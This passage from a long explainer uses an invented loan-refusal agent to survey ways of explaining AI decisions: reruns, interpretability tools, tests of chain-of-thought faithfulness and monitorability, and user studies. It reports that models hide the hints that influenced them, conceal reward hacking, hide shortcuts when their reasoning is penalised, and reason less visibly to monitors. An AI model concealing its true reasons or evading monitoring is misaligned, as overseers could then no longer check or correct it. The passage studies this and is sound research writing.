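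The records are easy to inspect, but the decisions weren't consistently better. On 36 invented cases, four models got 28, 22, 33 and 28 right within this system, and 35, 19, 32 and 32 right when they judged the whole case in one go. The model that gained most from the system wrongly accepted five bills with it and 14 without it. In one case, a model working alone noted that a billing code wasn't in the catalogue but approved the bill anyway, which the fixed rule makes impossible.

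The quote requirement led the system to reject 21 judgements, 19 of which had been correct. The code also checks only that the quoted words are in the notes, not that they support the judgement. Hölter and colleagues admit that a single matching letter would pass. In the loan case, the out-of-date debt would pass too, because the figure of 1,350 is in the bureau's record. The lender would need another rule, such as sending the file to a loan officer when a bank hasn't updated its entry for two months.

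*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, for checking loans to companies. A language model first turns the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending policy into separate rules, which experts can inspect and correct. It then checks an application against one rule at a time and gives a verdict with a justification. In five attempts at the first stage, the model extracted 34 to 36 rules each time, always including the 16 that an expert considered critical.

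Voboril applied 36 rules to 11 real applications that contained 13 known exceptions to the policy. The system marked 11 of these exceptions and found others that the bank's staff had overlooked. It detected one of the two it missed, but passed it as compliant because the application already mentioned it. For the other, it could not determine whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an old one. The system returned a verdict other than "compliant" in 106 of the 396 checks, almost ten per application. Some of these were false alarms, but counting them all would have taken too much of the experts' time. Having a verdict for each rule narrows down where to look for a mistake. However, the model also writes the justification for each verdict, which may not reflect how it reached that verdict.

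Developers can apply the same idea to an agent's actions by fixing its plan before it starts. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a design in which the model may draft a plan, but explicit rules in the surrounding software govern how the agent adopts, monitors and revises it. The loan agent's plan would list the five steps from reading the application to writing the letter. If the model then tried to search the web for the applicant's name, the harness could block the search, or log a change of plan for someone to review. An auditor would see when the agent departed from the plan, but not why the model tried to search. An agent with a rigid plan also handles unusual applications badly.

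### Changing an input and running the agent again

The lender can find out what would have changed the decision without rebuilding its agent. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. If *f*(*x*) is the decision for an application *x*, the lender looks for the *x*′ closest to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). Under the lender's policy, the applicant would no longer be refused if their payments fell by 150, to 1,200, because that is exactly 40% of their income of 3,000. The same would happen if their income rose to 3,375. Both explanations are correct, but the second is more useful to an applicant who is about to get a pay rise.

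Those figures come from the policy, and the agent may not follow the policy every time. The lender can find out only by running it repeatedly. Suppose it runs the agent 100 times on the application as it stood, 100 times without the entry for the repaid loan, and 100 times without the applicant's postcode. These results are invented:

| Input removed | Refusals with it | Refusals without it | Difference |
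|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date loan entry | 92 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 84 points |
| Postcode | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 1 point |

The loan entry clearly drove the refusals. With 100 runs on each side, the 95% confidence interval for its effect is about 76 to 92 points. For the postcode it is about −7 to 9, so the test rules out a large effect but not a small one. The lender would need about 6,000 runs on each side to narrow the margin to one point either way.

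The first row also shows two kinds of error that the lender wasn't looking for. Eight runs approved an applicant whose recorded debts were over the limit, and eight refused one whose debts were under it. Computing the ratio and choosing the outcome in code would prevent both errors, as long as the model passed the right figures to the code.

The result depends on what the lender changes and where it restarts the run. If the lender deleted the whole bureau record, the agent might refuse only because a document was missing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such tests, includes methods that replace an event with a plausible alternative instead of deleting it. Restarting from the beginning adds noise, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp continue from a saved state. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) narrows the test further by editing only what the model sees at one decision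 and comparing repeated samples of that decision.

Even then, the result shows how the agent tends to behave, not what it would have done in that particular run. Finding that out requires keeping the random draws the same too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) saves the draws that the model used to pick each word, then replays the run with those draws and an edited instruction. A lender that runs its own copy of a model could do this, but one that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the draws.

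Removing one input at a time can mislead when inputs interact. Take the out-of-date loan entry and the late phone bill, and imagine two agents. For one, either item is enough to cause a refusal. For the other, it takes both. The table gives refusals out of 100:

| What the record contains | Agent for which either is enough | Agent that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Loan entry and phone bill | 92 | 92 |
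| Loan entry only | 92 | 8 |
| Phone bill only | 92 | 8 |
| Neither | 8 | 8 |

With the first agent, removing either item leaves the refusals at 92, so someone who tested the items one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. With the second, removing either item brings the refusals down to 8, so each appears responsible for the full 84-point drop, and the two effects add up to 168.

*Causal Agent Replay* divides the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could have been added. For the loan entry, that is

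½ × [(entry only − neither) + (both − bill only)].

This comes to ½ × (84 + 0) = 42 for the first agent and ½ × (0 + 84) = 42 for the second. The shares now add up to 84, but they are the same for both agents, even though an applicant has to clear up both items with the first agent and only one with the second. The lender should therefore keep all four rates as well as the shares. With fifty inputs there are more than a quadrillion combinations, so in practice the lender could test only a sample.

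The postcode result has the same weakness. If the agent can work out the neighbourhood from the address of the applicant's bank branch, removing the postcode changes little, even though the agent might still treat neighbourhoods differently.

Steps in a run also interact. When the software redoes an early step, the agent also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. *Causal Agent Replay* addresses this with a method that attributes the outcome to the latest step at which a retry still changes it. Its tests used artificial processes with known answers. One process failed only when two steps both went wrong, and the method assigned those steps nearly equal shares of responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45, and almost none to a third step. These results show that the arithmetic works, but real agents are more complicated. For example, their tools have effects in the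 world, so the lender would have to replace them with stand-ins to keep test runs from sending letters.

### Looking inside the model

Reruns can show that the loan entry mattered, but not how the model used it. To find out how, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace a model's internal steps with attribution graphs, which they also used to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They first train a replacement model that imitates Haiku but is built from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered others, ending with the model's next word. The researchers remove the weakest links and group related features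 by hand.

In their simplest example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the original model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it used the route through Texas. That wasn't the only route, because the graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

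Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the original model draws on. A trained person usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the experiments. Each graph explains only one word of the output, and a loan file has thousands of words.

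Some of that work is now automatic. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it group them. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step in 97. They then had it annotate 1,000 graphs for ordinary Wikipedia text, and a second model picked out the ones worth a person examining. This speeds up reading the graphs, but someone still has to test them by intervening in the original model.

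Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations directly into English, without building a graph. They train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The first copy gets a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

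Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, the model received a result from a tool, ignored it and repeated an answer it had produced earlier. The same problem could easily arise in the loan run. A trace would show the mismatch but not the reason. The descriptions indicated that the model was relying on its stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this.

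The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. One check is to edit a description, rebuild the activation from it and see if the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in this way worked about half the time.

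Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to how the method's descriptions are scored. Rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to identify it, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to one book without revealing what it's about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in the scoring requires the text to be meaningful. They keep it readable by starting training with ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from that style. The objection is strong against anyone who would put such a description in a refusal letter, but weaker against a developer who treats the description as a lead and then tests it.

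Other methods of reading activations have different limitations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the method with "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about an activation, and with the "logit lens", which shows the words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped computing at that point. All three read one layer of the model at one position in the text, so users have to know which layer and position to examine. They also need access to the activations, which a lender that rents a closed model doesn't have. A lender that uses an open model may find the method easier to use, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained pairs for several popular open models.

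### Which approach answers whose question?

The people who ask about the refusal need different methods, and the lender can combine several of them in one agent.

| Approach | Question about the refusal | Who can use the answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal tree | Why did the agent refuse instead of approving? | Loan officer, applicant | Options the programmers left out |
| Model reconciliation | What does the agent's picture contain that mine doesn't? | Applicant, loan officer | Whose picture is right |
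| Decision in code | Which figures and which rule led to the refusal? | Applicant, loan officer, auditor | Whether the figures are true |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have led to an approval? | Applicant | How the agent weighed everything else |
| Replay with one input changed | Did the loan entry, the phone bill or the postcode matter? | Auditor, developer | Combinations nobody tested |
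| Attribution graphs and activation descriptions | What did the model compute before it wrote "refused"? | Developer with access to the model | Most of the computation |

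## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A lender can rely on the model's written reasoning instead of these methods only if that reasoning reflects what produced the decision. The trace of the refused loan includes the model's remark that the application fails the 40% limit. The lender could copy this remark into the letter almost word for word, but if something else produced the refusal, the applicant would get a false reason that sounds clear and sensible.

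Language models sometimes give false accounts of how they reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but it had actually used two parallel paths. It gave that account after it had answered, though. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers could be more reliable, because the model takes in its earlier steps as it continues and can use them.

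### Planting a cause

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what in fact produced the output. For written reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as how far the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. Researchers can seldom observe those mechanisms directly. Many of them therefore plant a cause of their own and check whether the reasoning reports it:

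1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = (switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

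If a hint changes a model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its written reasoning includes an acknowledgment of the hint in 50 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the sample questions so that the position of the right answers followed a pattern. The models followed these cues without mentioning them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the resulting text as rationalisation, because the text justified answers the models had taken from superficial features of the prompt.

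Developers then began training models to reason at length, and it seemed possible that these models would be more open about their reasons. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them on exam questions from two collections, one at graduate level. Richard Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that they used six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer left in the question's metadata, and information obtained unethically. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time; DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space.

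Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did.

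So the figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. But even the best model in Young's test left out the decisive hint about one time in ten, and the average rates varied widely by kind of hint. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to the wish to agree with someone 53.9% of the time. A lender's file might contain either kind, such as an earlier refusal of the same applicant or a note in which a loan officer calls the application weak. If the agent followed the note, its reasoning might still mention only the ratio.

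Whether a hint is harmful or helpful can matter even more. Young describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may comment on an input that looks like a problem but silently use one that looks like help. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on a cue's position and form. A lender therefore can't apply a published percentage for its model to its own loan files.

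### What does a missing mention prove?

It is hard to judge whether a passage acknowledges a hint. A model might write "the professor suggests C, but let me check" and then give a faulty argument for C, so that the passage mentions the hint but denies its influence. When Young applied three automatic ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates of acknowledgment differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree, two of the methods had a kappa of only 0.06, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. Differences of a few points between models, or between studies that judged the text differently, therefore mean very little.

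The 2026 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also disputes the idea behind the count, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right for some cases. Suppose a hint makes a model look at option C more carefully, and the model then finds a sound argument for C and relies on it. The argument accurately describes the last part of the process but leaves out why the model looked more carefully at C. Whether that omission matters depends on who is asking. A loan applicant, for example, would want to know that a loan officer's note had prompted the agent to look for grounds to refuse.

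*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes a reasonable standard, that written reasoning ought to reveal the key factors that influenced the answer, though it can't and shouldn't reflect every detail of the model's computation. By that standard, an agent's reasoning could leave out the date format used in the bureau's record, but it would have to mention the late phone bill if removing the bill made refusals much rarer.

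Hint tests are also limited because they look for one planted cue, while real decisions have causes nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for such causes by changing ordinary prompts and checking whether the answers change. In one example, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The paper classifies this as reasoning that misses the cause. It also reports cases where the model said nothing false, but nobody could have predicted its action from what it had written.

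Contradictions can also expose unfaithful reasoning, without any planted cue. If a model answers yes to "Is X greater than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, yes to "Is Y greater than X?", and argues for its answer each time, at least one argument justifies an answer the model reached some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used ordinary questions of this kind and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

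Other researchers edit the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then had Claude models complete their answers. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after an error is added to step three, that step probably didn't produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires explanations to leave out any step that can be replaced with its opposite without changing the answer, because such a step is irrelevant.

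Some of the written reasoning seems to come too late to affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70% to 85% of the way through its reasoning, and another in which models decided on an answer before they wrote any reasoning. A lender who wants to quote the model's reasoning for a refusal would naturally choose the sentence just before it, which may have influenced the refusal least.

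Editing tests and hint tests can give opposite results for the same text. A model that knows the sum of 1,350 and 500 without working it out could still write correct steps for the addition. Those steps would fail an editing test because the model doesn't need them, though they wouldn't mislead anyone about how to get the sum. Conversely, a model might rely on all the lines it wrote but leave out the hint that led to them, and so pass an editing test and fail a hint test. Letizia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object that both kinds of test measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not what happens inside the model. That is true, but the outputs matter more to an applicant. If a test shows that the phone bill changed the refusals but never appeared in the reasoning, that is good evidence that the reasoning is incomplete, whatever the mechanism.

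### When a model needs the text

The case for trusting written reasoning rests on a limit in how language models compute. Most models pass the text through their layers once for each word fragment they produce, which limits how many consecutive steps they can take before the next fragment. To take more, a model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that on hard enough tasks the text is therefore part of the computation, so anyone who reads it sees some of that computation. They called this a new and fragile opportunity.

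On this view, low scores in hint tests are less alarming than they look. A model doesn't need written reasoning to copy an answer that a professor has suggested, so the hint can easily influence the answer without appearing in the text. A 2025 METR post, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), makes a similar point. According to the post's title, written reasoning "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'".

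OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues (December 2025), tried to measure how informative it is. Monitorability here means how well a reader, who may be a person or another model, can tell from the reasoning what influenced the behaviour. The reasoning needn't state the cause outright, as long as the reader can work it out. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three types of test in the collection:

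- **Intervention:** researchers change the input, check whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask whether a reader could infer the reason from the text.
- **Process:** the model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes to the solution, and the reader looks for signs of the route it took.
- **Outcome-property:** the researchers know something about the output by design, and the reader looks for evidence that the model's decision made use of it.

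In the loan example, the lender would run an intervention test by adding the late phone bill to a set of files and finding the ones the agent now refuses. The lender would then give the agent's reasoning to someone who didn't know about the change and ask what led to each refusal. A loan officer does much the same when a customer complains, so this measure suits the lender better than a count of explicit admissions.

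Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally more monitorable, while Chen and colleagues had found that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer. Both can be true, because a long passage gives a reader more evidence, and a model may need many words to justify an answer it took from elsewhere. Longer reasoning isn't always more monitorable, though. DiffusionGemma wrote less than the comparable Gemma model on every one of these tests and was about as monitorable.

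*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tests Korbak and colleagues' argument from difficulty. It adapts Guan and colleagues' score to count only the cases in which the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. Some failures remained, though the argument alone would lead us to expect few. A model may need the text for one part of a task while another part influences the answer without appearing in the text. Suppose an applicant has irregular earnings, and the agent has to write out twelve monthly figures to find the average. The sum will be in the text because the model needs it there. But if the late phone bill made the model exclude the best month as untypical, the text might give a different reason for excluding it, or none.

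Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes from tests of new models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of the findings, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work.

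The loan decision is far below either figure. A person can divide 1,350 by 3,000 and compare the result with 40% in less than a minute, so a current model does not need to write anything to reach the refusal. Most decisions that legally require an explanation, such as refusing credit or a phone contract, are closer in difficulty to this one than to competition mathematics. The best argument for trusting written reasoning is therefore weakest for the decisions in which applicants would most often receive such reasoning.

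Two tests would do much to settle the question for a given task. The lender could run the agent on a few hundred old applications, with and without written reasoning. If the decisions are equally good both ways, the model doesn't need the text, and the argument from difficulty offers no assurance. If the decisions are worse without it, the lender could plant known influences in the files and see how often readers identify them from the reasoning. A high success rate would support Korbak and colleagues' view for that task, though the results might not carry over to the next version of the model.

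### How training changes the text

Much of a model's reasoning style comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Such a score rewards the model neither for reporting nor for concealing how it reached the answer.

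The evidence on how this kind of training affects faithfulness is mixed. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, faithfulness improved modestly and then levelled off. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which similar training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without changing accuracy. The starting models and measures differ, which may explain the disagreement. A supplier that reports only better accuracy therefore hasn't shown that the model's reasoning is as faithful as before.

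Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could score well by using hints instead of doing the task, a form of reward hacking. The models learned to exploit the hints and disclosed this even less often, less than 2% of the time.

Training can also change the written reasoning. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of the run, terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

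A similar run helps to show that the penalty was responsible. Google excluded the reasoning from the scoring in that run, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to models that people use. Its reasoning also still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end. But mentions fell, as one would expect, and Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

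A lender could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its engineers notice that the agent's reasoning sometimes mentions the applicant's postcode, and they fine-tune the model with a penalty for every such mention. The model would mention the postcode less often but might still use it, and anyone who read the traces would conclude that the problem was solved. To find out whether it was, the lender would have to change the postcode and rerun the agent, and the penalty would have made its traces less useful.

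Training for good behaviour can have side effects of its own. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where a model has to stick to a source document and departs from it instead, which the paper attributes to alignment training, the stage meant to make models helpful and safe. The paper sorted the written reasoning of three models on sources that it calls "opposing":

- In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet's reasoning made a case against the source, for instance that it was misinformation, and the model then departed from it.
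- GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the structure of the document and depart from it without ever raising the issue.
- DeepSeek-V3 remained true to the source, in its reasoning as well, in 81.3% of cases.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* considers Claude's pattern the most dangerous for interpreting a model, because the reasoning looks responsible even though the model has replaced its task with a different one. It still explains more than GPT-4o's silence. An auditor who has both the instruction and the reasoning can see that the model was told to follow the document and can read its argument for not doing so. The danger arises when the auditor sees only the reasoning. If the lender's agent ever argued that the 40% limit was unfair and approved someone above it, the trace would need to include the policy for an auditor to recognize the departure.

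Developers now report that their newer models' written reasoning is harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra much less monitorable than that of its earlier models. OpenAI still released the model. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative.

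The model's design may be part of the cause. According to press reports that OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed, GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Some research models already reason entirely in numbers, with no text between the question and the answer. If such designs spread, a trace could contain less written reasoning, or none, however carefully the lender kept it.

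Outsiders can't check most of what developers report. Davies and Bearman checked disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators, including scores on faithfulness tests. Each indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five. The companies mostly used their own private tests, and without standard methods nobody can fairly compare their models. Reproducing a faithfulness score also requires the original reasoning, which companies are often reluctant to share.

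### Full text, a summary or nothing

How a lender can use written reasoning depends on how much of it the supplier provides. The lender can keep the full text if it runs an open-weight model, such as one of the DeepSeek, Qwen or OLMo models in Young's study, on its own computers. Suppliers of closed models share less. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the full text, while DeepSeek's own service showed it in full. What a supplier provides can change from one model to the next, and some settings return only the final answer, so the lender should find out what it will receive before it designs its records.

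Davies and Bearman mention two reasons companies withhold the reasoning text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Neither reason has much to do with a loan, but the companies withhold the text from the lender too.

A summary is further removed from whatever produced the decision than the full reasoning is, because it can omit things the reasoning contains. Suppose the late phone bill was decisive in 100 refusals. If the full reasoning mentions the bill in 70 of them, and the summaries keep four in five of those mentions, someone who reads only the summaries will find the bill in 56. In the other 44, they won't know whether the model never wrote about the bill or the summary left it out.

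| What the lender receives | What it can report about the refusal | What it can't learn from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Which figures and policy passages the model wrote about, and the step where it compared them | Whether something the text never mentions changed the outcome |
| Summary | The main considerations that the summary retains | Also whether the full text mentioned something else |
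| No reasoning | The inputs, tool results and outcome in the rest of the trace | Any reason that the model wrote down |

The applicant usually learns less than the lender, because a refusal letter is part of the agent's final output and not of its reasoning. Young searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and about 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. The answers may also just be brief, since nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is less likely to learn of the influence. A loan officer who asks the agent to write the letter should therefore compare it with the reasoning and look into anything the letter omits.

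Even with the full text, the lender would be unwise to tell the applicant that the agent refused "because" of a sentence in it, since that sentence is only a declared relation. European law entitles the applicant to the procedure and principles actually applied, not just a plausible account of them. The lender could use the sentence to decide what to test. If the reasoning cites the ratio, the lender can rerun the agent with the repaid loan removed. If the refusals then stop, the lender has grounds for the letter that don't depend on what the model wrote. If they continue, something else in the file is causing them, and the lender can avoid sending the applicant the wrong reason.

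## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The lender can check its refusal letter for accuracy without showing it to anyone, but it can only learn whether the letter helps by watching what applicants and loan officers do with it. Researchers began running such experiments well before language models. In many of them, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's output whether or not it was right.

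### What counts as help

An explanation might improve at least five things:

- understanding, such as whether a loan officer can say which figures the agent used
- spotting errors, such as the loan the applicant had already repaid
- appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong
- contesting a decision
- trust in the system

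*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked, and distinguishes it from recourse, which is about getting a better result next time. This applicant needs to know which debts the lender counted so that they can contest the refusal. Telling them to cut their payments by 150 a month offers only recourse.

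Trust is the easiest of the five to measure, because researchers can ask people about it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, most of which used questionnaires, found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. That correlation is weak, and even a strong one wouldn't show that the systems deserved the trust.

Suppose the agent drafts 100 loan refusals, 10 of them wrong. Without explanations, a loan officer upholds 81 of the 90 right refusals and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. With explanations, the officer trusts the agent more and upholds 88 of the right refusals and 9 of the wrong ones. The officer's correct judgments rise from 85 to 89, but three more applicants are wrongly refused. Overall accuracy can hide this increase, so a useful study reports separately how people treat right and wrong outputs.

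Studies have found that people's trust in an AI system doesn't always match how well they judge its output. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the more people agreed with and trusted a model's reasoning, the fewer of its errors they detected. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanations increased people's trust and links this increase to overreliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. Lower trust doesn't guarantee better judgment. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links each claim in a model's answer to its evidence. People trusted the model less with this display, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

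### Experiments before language models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict apartment prices using a simple model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the formula behind it. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

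Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether a person and an AI system could do better together than either could alone. They used three datasets and a system about as accurate as their participants. The teams outperformed both the people and the system working alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They only made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

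*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay, and all three affected overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, and that explanations can reduce overreliance under some conditions. For example, a loan officer with 200 files to clear is unlikely to read a 30-page trace to check one of them, but might ask a question about a particular debt.

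### When the explanation is fluent text

A language model can write a persuasive explanation for any answer, even a wrong one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

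Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. People relied on wrong answers less when they noticed an inconsistency in the explanation or were given sources they could click on. The sources also increased reliance on right answers. For the loan officer, the obvious source is the bureau's record, but opening it helps only if something there makes the officer doubt the entry for 300.

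In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of text on people who mostly couldn't check the answers of the model, DeepSeek-R1, themselves. The participants were five groups of 25 high school graduates, and the questions came from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

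| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who saw the one-sided argument did accept slightly more wrong answers. Arguments on both sides look best for catching mistakes, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

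The participants' own ratings were unreliable. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the written reasoning, even though a different model had written the argument after the AI answered.

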